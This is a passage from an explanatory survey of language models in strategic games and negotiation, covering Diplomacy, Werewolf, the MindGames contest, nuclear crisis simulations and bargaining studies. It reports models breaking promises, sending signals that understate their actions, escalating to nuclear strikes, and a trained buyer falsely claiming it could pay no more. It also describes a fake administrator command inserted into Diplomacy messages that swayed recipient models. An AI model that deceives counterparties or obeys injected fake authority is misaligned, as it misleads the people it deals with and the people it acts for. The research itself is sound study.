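A could try to change B's mind by warning that C is about to attack. However, B knows that A would benefit from this warning even if it were false. Suppose B thinks A would certainly send the warning if C were about to attack, and would send it with probability *w* if C were not. After the warning, B's estimate of *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*w*). If B thinks A would send the warning either way, *w* is 1 and the warning has no effect. The warning keeps B at home only if *w* is below about 0.22. A therefore also has to estimate how honest B thinks A is,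 which depends on A's past behavior.

With seven players, each has to consider six others, each of whom has beliefs about six players. That makes 36 beliefs to track at this level alone.

### Cicero's two parts

The board game Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power. They negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Armies are equally strong, so a player usually needs another player's help to take a well-defended territory, but no promise is binding. Some territories contain supply centres, and a player can keep one army or fleet for each centre they control.

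In 2022, researchers at Meta introduced Cicero, the first AI system to reach human-level performance in the full game of Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system trained partly by reinforcement learning. Cicero inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from their conversations, planned its moves, and wrote messages to support the plan. The language model had only 2.7 billion parameters and did not have to find a good strategy by itself.

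Cicero's ranking therefore doesn't show how well a language model can play Diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero won most of its games but had not mastered communication and persuasion. It lists keeping words and actions consistent among the abilities a true master would need. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that an earlier system had reached superhuman play in versions of the game without communication.

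### Diplomacy without a planning module

General-purpose models struggled with Diplomacy at first. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal single-player version. Some otherwise strong models, such as o1-mini, failed to attack another power's units to gain supply centres.

A few months later, in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general models play the complete game without a planning module or special training. Their harness still did some of the analysis by listing each unit's nearest enemies, the nearest supply centres and the shortest routes to them. It also listed the legal moves, kept a private diary for each model, and prompted the model again after an invalid answer.

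Each model played France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score adds the years survived, up to 25, to the number of supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6 and the weakest model, Gemma 3 12B, 29.4. France would score 29 by surviving all 25 years and finishing with four centres, one more than it starts with. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders.

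The results depended heavily on the prompt. Models often ordered their units to stay where they were, so Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to demand attacks. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. Because the prompt told the model to attack, part of this improvement in strategy came from the researchers.

To measure honesty, one copy of GPT-4o was used to identify promises in the messages and another to check whether the next orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of promises each model broke over eight games per model.

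| Model | Staying neutral | Defence, such as not attacking | Joining an attack | Supporting another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit them most, but there is a simpler explanation. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while supporting another unit requires one particular valid order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that forgot all its promises would produce much the same pattern. Kimi-K2's broken defence promises are harder to explain this way, because breaking a non-aggression pact usually requires an attack.

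Talking may even have reduced o3's lead over Kimi-K2, which was 3.1 points in games without messages but only 0.65 in games with them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. However, the scores had margins of error of about three points, so chance could explain the change.

### Finding the werewolf

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are werewolves, who know one another, and the rest are villagers, who don't know anyone else's role. The werewolves secretly eliminate a player each night. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to eliminate a suspect. An accusation gives the others evidence about both the accuser and the accused, because a werewolf has a reason to accuse villagers.

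Kaggle's Game Arena added Werewolf in February 2026 as its first team game played entirely in natural language. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the top two models, as they were in chess. Kelly writes that the models noticed when a player's public claims didn't match their votes, and used this to win over teammates. This skill is useful but may require only careful reading of the game record.

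The Werewolf leaderboard uses an "equilibrium rating" instead of the Elo ratings that the Arena uses for chess. Such methods generally treat choosing a model as a move in a larger game, find an equilibrium mix of models, and rate each model by its results against that mix. Suppose X always beats Y, Y always beats Z, and Z always beats X, so each wins half its games. If someone enters a second copy of Y, X's win rate rises to two-thirds, although X plays no better. X's equilibrium rating stays the same, because the two copies of Y split the weight that Y had alone in the mix.

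A villager can win thanks to teammates or a lucky vote, so a rating based on wins cannot show whether a model recognised a particular lie. *WOLF* (2025) therefore evaluates deception statement by statement. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) makes a similar criticism of research on Diplomacy and analyses the tactics in players' messages.

### What the MindGames winners added

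The MindGames competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 drew 944 agents from 76 teams. An agent here is a model plus the software around it. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the paper by the organisers and teams, reports that agents played four games. The last column of the table gives the share of final-stage games in which at least one player made an invalid move.

| Game | Players | What they do | Games with errors |
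|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | Secretly divide troops among battlefields | 8.5% |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | Talk, then cooperate with or betray each opponent | 0% |
| Codenames | 4, in two teams | Give one-word clues that a partner must interpret | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | Find or hide the mafia | 50.3% |

The zero is partly due to the software, which replaced every invalid choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma with cooperation.

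A team called In2AI won both divisions of the contest that combined the first three games, one limited to open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters and the other allowing any model. As in chess, specialised training mattered more than size. In2AI trained a version of Qwen3-8B on the games through reinforcement learning, used it in both divisions, and finished ahead of agents that relied on prompting GPT-5.

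Other successful teams added software instead. STARS had its model write code that read the state of the game, calculated possible moves and checked them against the rules. In Secret Mafia, several leading agents kept a record of the players and their likely roles. Some teams also separated their agents' private reasoning from their public statements, because agents on the mafia side had been giving away their teammates' identities.

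Extra structure did not always help. One team gave its Secret Mafia agent a module for memory and deduction, and the agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%, probably because the model wrote unreliable summaries and then acted on them. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model using the same structure, the win rate rose to 45%.

The Secret Mafia ranking is weak evidence of social skill. The top-ranked small agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, and 61 games ended in a forfeit caused by an opponent's error. Games that ended early averaged fewer than three turns, compared with the usual 8 to 12. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking largely reflects which agents survived other agents' mistakes.

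### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention (the signal) and chose an action. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that took the action knew this was an accident.

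| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Signals that matched actions | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72–75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 72–75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 79% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall. At low levels of conflict, 84% of Claude's signals matched its actions, but at the middle levels its action was more extreme than its signal 70% of the time. According to Payne's description of the rules, neither side saw the other's signal until the turn was over, so a false signal could only affect what the opponent expected on later moves.

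At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% included a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. After a nuclear action, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

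Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules may explain much of it. The side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. Both sides lose military strength, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins. Under these rules, a player who wants to win has good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. However, Payne cites an earlier study of a US–China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts.

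Most strikingly, GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all, but it escalated sharply and usually won when a deadline made defeat final. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the other scenario details. He also warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme and that the study did not use the companies' most capable models.

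### Models of other minds or familiar phrases

Payne argues that the models in his study reason about what their opponents believe and intend. A rival explanation is that they imitate the way strategists talk. A model trained on Cold War histories can write that the enemy may mistake restraint for weakness because such sentences are common in those histories, without working out what its current opponent believes or using the answer to choose its move.

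Some of the most impressive statements in the crisis games clearly came from the prompt. Payne describes the models' reasoning about each other as spontaneous, but the procedure required them to assess how well the opponent could predict their moves. The profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. When Gemini played this leader, it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, and Claude made a similar remark in the same role.

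Payne replies that the models received the same descriptions and still behaved very differently, whichever side they played. So the prompt can't explain all of their behaviour. But a fixed tendency towards restraint or aggression would also make the models differ, even if none of them could work out what its opponent was thinking.

The forecasts are a better test, because a model has to commit to a prediction. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale with a top value of 1,000. Forecasts are evidence of insight into the opponent only if they beat the simple rule that it will repeat its last action. This rule works well while an opponent is consistent and fails when its situation changes. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 had chosen major conventional operations for five turns. Claude noted this and predicted the same again, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear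 weapons. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. These failures suggest that the models' forecasts depended more on the recent pattern of moves than on their reasoning about each other.

The opponents also failed to learn that Claude tended to go further than it announced, although their records of past turns showed it. GPT-5.2 even interpreted the mismatch as poor self-control.

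Lying is a less demanding test than detecting lies, because a liar knows the truth and needs only a plausible alternative, while a listener has to infer what the speaker knows and wants. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, reasoning models were often very good at deceiving others but worse at detecting deception. One would expect this gap if much of their apparent social skill comes from fluent writing.

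Secret Mafia shows the same imbalance. One MindGames team reported that its agent won 88% to 96% of games as mafia but at first only 16% as a villager. If two of the six players are mafia, the doctor never saves anyone and each day's vote eliminates a random player, the villagers win only by hitting a mafia member on the first day (a 2 in 5 chance) and again on the second (1 in 3). That happens about 13% of the time, so the agent did barely better than random voting. Its villager win rate rose to 60% with software that kept an explicit record of beliefs, desires and intentions. The original agent therefore had the information it needed for better deductions but had not used it well.

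Duffy and colleagues found another weakness in models playing Diplomacy. They had one player insert a fake administrator's command into its messages, ordering the recipient to obey. This succeeded in 31% of attempts, about as often as the best form of ordinary persuasion, and changed allegiances more than twice as much. Even a simple model of the sender would give the recipient grounds to doubt that a rival could issue such commands. But all the recipients were copies of Mistral-Small, and stronger models may be harder to fool.

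Some evidence suggests that models do more than imitate. In the generated betting games described earlier, frontier models replied almost perfectly to unfamiliar strategies when given descriptions of them. So the best models can work out a good reply from a description of another player, at least in small games. There is much weaker evidence that they can infer such a description from an opponent's words and actions.

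A direct test would keep the position fixed and change only what one player has heard. In the three-country example, a model playing A should guard the border if C has reassured B, and seize the city if B has good reason to expect C's attack. An imitator might respond in both cases to the most obvious fact, that C is going to attack B. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) takes a step toward such a test by measuring how each accusation in Werewolf changes an observer's beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. An observer who considers only the accusation would become equally suspicious of the accused whoever made it, while one who models the accuser would also consider what the accuser stood to gain.

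## Negotiating

Unlike chess players, a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal. They still disagree about the price, so each has to push for a good share of the gain without losing the deal or taking too long to reach it.

### Dividing a surplus

A reservation value is the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest price a seller will accept. Suppose a seller won't take less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer won't pay more than $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $40 gap is the surplus. At $70, the seller gets $10, or 25% of the surplus, and the buyer gets the other 75%. Individual rationality means never accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. If the buyer's limit were $50, no price would suit both sides, and they should walk away.

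Economists express the loss from delay as a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 per round, a gain of $10 is worth $9 if the agreement comes one round later and $8.10 if two rounds later.

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two players should divide a surplus if they take turns making offers, know each other's reservation values and have no deadline. Let *x* be the share that the player making the offer can keep. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one and can keep *x* then, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The first player therefore has to offer 0.9*x* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, which gives *x* = 1 / 1.9, or about 53%. If the bicycle seller makes the first offer, the price is about $81, and the buyer accepts at once.

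Patience matters much more than going first. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4, then by the same reasoning a buyer who goes first gets 0.6 / (1 − 0.36), or about 94% of the surplus.

Nobody waits in Rubinstein's model, because both players can work out the result in advance, but private information can cause delay. Suppose the bicycle is worth either $100 or $70 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. The buyer would claim it is worth $70 in either case, so the seller learns nothing from the claim. But the seller can ask for $73 and lower the price to $70 in the next round. A buyer with the higher value gains $27 by paying $73 now and 0.9 × $30 = $27 by waiting, so that buyer has no reason to wait. A buyer with the lower value has to wait for the $70 price. The seller earns $11 on average, compared with $10 from asking for $70 immediately.

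The seller would earn even more by insisting on $100, but after a refusal the seller would be tempted to lower the price, and the buyer can foresee this. Good bargaining can therefore involve some delay when information is private.

### Nearly every deal, but late

*NegotiationArena* (2024), an early set of bargaining games by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, found that language models could make deals but often bargained poorly. *LLM-Deliberation* (2023), by Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, tested models in negotiations among several parties. Both used models that are now old, and later studies have found that results depend heavily on which models negotiate and how their users set them up.

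*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the most detailed of these later studies, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 per unit, the buyer resells it for $60, and they have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds and can include messages with their offers. The prompts give the costs, the probabilities and both discount factors, but no strategy.

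Liang and Xu compared the results with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side draws the correct conclusions from the other's offers. Models paired with copies of themselves reached a deal in 98.9% of 2,160 negotiations. The table shows how long they took to agree and how much of the largest possible surplus they obtained.

| Negotiators | Average rounds | Surplus, ignoring delay | Surplus after discounting |
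|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 50.8% |
| Bayesian equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

A model can therefore close almost every deal and still lose much of their value. In one setting, the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9. A third-round deal that makes each side $1,000 is then worth only $160 to the buyer and $810 to the seller, less than half of the $2,000 total it would have been worth in the first round.

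The sellers' opening offers help explain the delay. In equilibrium, a seller who goes first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer counters in the second round. This works like the $73 price for the bicycle. The models instead opened with an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand. By the study's profit formula, an order of 60 units wastes about 17% of the surplus if demand is high and 38% if it is low, so the two sides need more rounds to find a better quantity.

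The prompts told the models what delay would cost, so the 66.2% figure shows that they were poor at pursuing the goal they had been given. It doesn't mean that a company using these models would lose a third of its profits, because a round between two models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounting as a stress test.

The oldest and weakest model from each company also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although the prompt forbade this. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the best models. Nearly all the loss-making contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that did not reason before answering. Both were also from the oldest generation, so the lack of written reasoning may not be the whole explanation. In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could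 expect to earn from reselling the product.

The models gave the more patient side more of the surplus, but they settled closer to an equal split than equilibrium predicts. When the buyer was much more patient than the seller, the buyer got 71% of the surplus, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40%, compared with about 13% in equilibrium.

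How well a model does also depends on its opponent. Qwen3-Max got 91% of the surplus as a buyer when it negotiated with a copy of itself, mainly because it is a weak seller. As a seller against the best OpenAI and Google models, it kept only 27% of the surplus, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. The format of the negotiation matters too. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 42% to 51%.

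### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities should be able to use them. If a car buyer badly wants a luxury interior and the seller hardly cares which interior the car has, the seller can offer the luxury interior in exchange for a higher price.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make such trades. A buyer and a seller negotiated over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, model, interior and warranty. Each side had its own randomly chosen priorities. In some conditions, the prompt also gave one or both sides a ranked summary of what the other wanted.

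The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition. A score of 0 means the deal is no better than walking away, and 1 means it is ideal. The scores are averages over completed deals.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
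| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's score fell when one would expect it to rise, though the fall is small enough to be due to chance. More of these negotiations also failed. If failed negotiations count as zero, the seller's average drops from 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's stays almost the same (0.57 and 0.56).

The models' written reasoning usually described the other side's priorities correctly, as expected when the prompt listed them, so the models hadn't overlooked this information. They used it to make concessions but didn't ask for enough in return. In deals where the seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the average final price was within $1,000 of the average in deals where the buyer gave way.

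Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to plan a trade before every offer by naming something to give up and something to ask for. Among informed negotiators, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient. Each proposal might be sensible by itself, but the next offer often didn't build on it.

These results seem to conflict with the generated betting games described earlier, where frontier models found nearly perfect replies once they knew what the opponent would do in each situation. A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities still has to work out over several rounds which offers it will accept. Cosentino and colleagues also did not test any of the frontier models that did well in the betting games, though they repeated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

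### The pull of the opening price

When people negotiate, the first number often pulls the final price towards it, an effect called anchoring. In the car experiment, too, the opening price predicted the final price much better than either side's interest in the price did.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique et al., 2025) looked for anchoring in newer models by repeating games from *NegotiationArena*. In 100 games between copies of the same model, the seller's reservation value was between 20 and 40 and the buyer's was between 60 and 80. The paper expressed each game's opening and final prices as positions between the two reservation values. The rank correlation between the opening and final positions was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

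These correlations are weaker evidence of anchoring than they appear. The sellers often opened at 50, whatever their costs. Suppose every game opened at 50 and ended at 48. With reservation values of 20 and 60, the opening and final positions would be 0.75 and 0.70. With values of 40 and 80, they would be 0.25 and 0.20. The correlation would be almost perfect even if the opening price had no influence on the final one. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, the buyer accepts the opening offer, so the two prices are identical without any bias. A better test would be to set the opening price at random and measure whether the final price changes with it.

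The habit of opening at round numbers is more clearly a weakness. A seller with costs of 22 and one with costs of 38 should rarely ask for the same price, and an opponent who knows about the habit could exploit it.

Ríos and colleagues also found consistent differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, a difference that a single score for negotiating ability would not show.

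### Tough opening offers

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models negotiate the prices of 600 products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Neither side knew the other's reservation value. For 200 of the products, the buyer's reservation value was below the seller's, so any deal had to be a loss for at least one side.

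OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the surplus in both roles, with 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. It also closed the most deals, at 98% as a buyer and 96% as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation value, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made large concessions to reach agreement. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, got only 24% of the surplus and closed the fewest deals (86%).

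With only five models, this comparison can't show that high opening prices caused o3's success. All the models also received advice from experts to open aggressively and concede gradually, so they did not discover the strategy themselves. o3 differed from the others in how well it carried out the advice.

A strong negotiator can also pressure a weaker one into a bad deal. When no profitable deal was possible and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its reservation value in 11.5% of negotiations. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private reservation values, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they make every worthwhile deal, however skilled they are.

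### What training changes

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the number of deals but reduced their share. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

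*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement from a simpler reward. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. Its reward for a worthwhile deal was its share of the surplus. It received nothing if the negotiation failed, a negative reward for a loss-making deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget. As with the training for written reasoning described earlier, the reward depended on the result, not on the quality of each step.

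The buyer's strategy changed several times during training:

- **Up to step 12**, its opening offers fell sharply.
- **From step 12 to step 20**, they were so low that many negotiations failed.
- **From step 20 to step 30**, it opened slightly higher and closed more deals.
- **After step 30**, its opening offers fell again, but it continued to close about 90% of the possible deals.

For one product, the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and paid the full $56. The trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

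The table compares average rewards and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. The seller used in training was an untrained copy of the same Qwen3 model, and software prevented it from selling below cost. The trained buyer had not negotiated with the GPT-5.4 seller before the test.

| Buyer | Reward, training seller | Deals | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.408 | 75.0% |
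| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.013 | 73.4% | −0.274 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.182 | 91.4% |

The comparison with the training seller favours the trained model, which had practised against it. The results against GPT-5.4 are a better test of general skill, and the trained model still did much better than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer. However, the paper reports 0.408 and 0.182 as both the average rewards and the shares of the surplus in completed deals, and the shares should be higher than the average rewards when some negotiations fail. If the numbers cover only completed deals, the average rewards would be about 0.31 and 0.17, so the trained model would still be well ahead.

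The trained buyer got a larger share of the available surplus for itself, but part of that gain came with a loss to the pair as a whole, because failed negotiations left more of the surplus unclaimed. Against GPT-5.4, a quarter of the trained buyer's negotiations failed, compared with fewer than one in ten for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to persuasion, but the trained model may have just learned to hold out longer. Testing it with only numerical offers would help separate the two explanations. Some of its messages were also dishonest. In the $30 purchase, the model wrote that it could go no higher, although its budget was $56. The reward did not penalize such claims.

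As with the chess training described earlier, the model improved greatly without any additional layers.

### Choosing among several buyers

A seller with several possible buyers also has to decide whom to talk to. The highest current bid is a poor guide, because a buyer with a large budget may open low. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that standard models often concentrate on the current highest bidder and don't find out whether another buyer would pay more.

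A seller negotiates with three buyers in separate conversations. In one example, it can send seven messages, with no more than three to each buyer. One buyer can always afford the full list price, one can pay 65% to 80% of it, and one can pay 40% to 55%. All three open at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever their budgets, so the seller can't tell from the opening bids who has the most money.

The seller can learn more about the buyers' budgets by asking each buyer for a high price and seeing how much they raise their bids. In the example, the list price was $34.99 and the seller's cost was $18.75. The buyers opened at $9.95, $10.45 and $9.28. When the seller asked the second buyer for the list price, that buyer raised the bid to $18, which was still below cost, so the seller tried another buyer for comparison. The second buyer's budget was $38.37, while the others had $17.64 and $25.83.

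Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of Qwen3 model to act as a seller. Its buyers were copies of the model from the previous experiment, which had learned to bargain hard. The seller first learned not to sell below cost, a mistake it had made in about a quarter of negotiations. It then learned to close more deals by contacting fewer buyers, but its prices were still close to cost.

It learned to look for the richest buyer only after that. From step 30 to step 72 of training, the average number of buyers it contacted rose to about 2.55. The share of its deals made with the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97%, and its average reward rose from about 0.07 to 0.55. The paper reports that the strategy also worked with other bargaining styles and budget distributions.

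By the end, the seller was getting about 68% of the possible surplus in each deal. Together with the average reward, this implies that roughly one negotiation in five still failed, although one buyer could always afford the list price.

### Comparisons with people

There is less evidence on how models compare with human negotiators. Liang and Xu cite laboratory experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people with private information usually reached agreement with little delay. This suggests people might be quicker than the models in the supply-chain study, but the games were different. Liang and Xu also cite a 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues, which found that models were more inclined than people to reach agreement. This increased the total gain but could make the split less equal.

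In another study they cite, by Chen and Huang, people playing retailers bargained with models playing suppliers. The models behaved much like human suppliers in many respects, but needed explicit guidance about the minimum profit to accept before their behaviour became stable.

Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices. Similarly, the least patient buyer among their own models got the smallest share of the surplus. They also describe bargaining programs that another team trained on eBay data. These programs did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer, but they exchanged only prices and did not use language.

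In a trial called Project Deal, Anthropic's employees let Claude models negotiate purchases and sales of their personal belongings without a person approving each step. According to Liang and Xu, more capable models sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. The result compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether the employees would have got better prices by negotiating themselves.

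Companies already use such systems. Walmart, for example, negotiates with thousands of smaller suppliers through software from Pactum. Commercial systems often include cost checks and human approval, which Liang and Xu deliberately left out of their tests. These safeguards can stop a contract that loses money, but they may still let through one that gives away most of the surplus.
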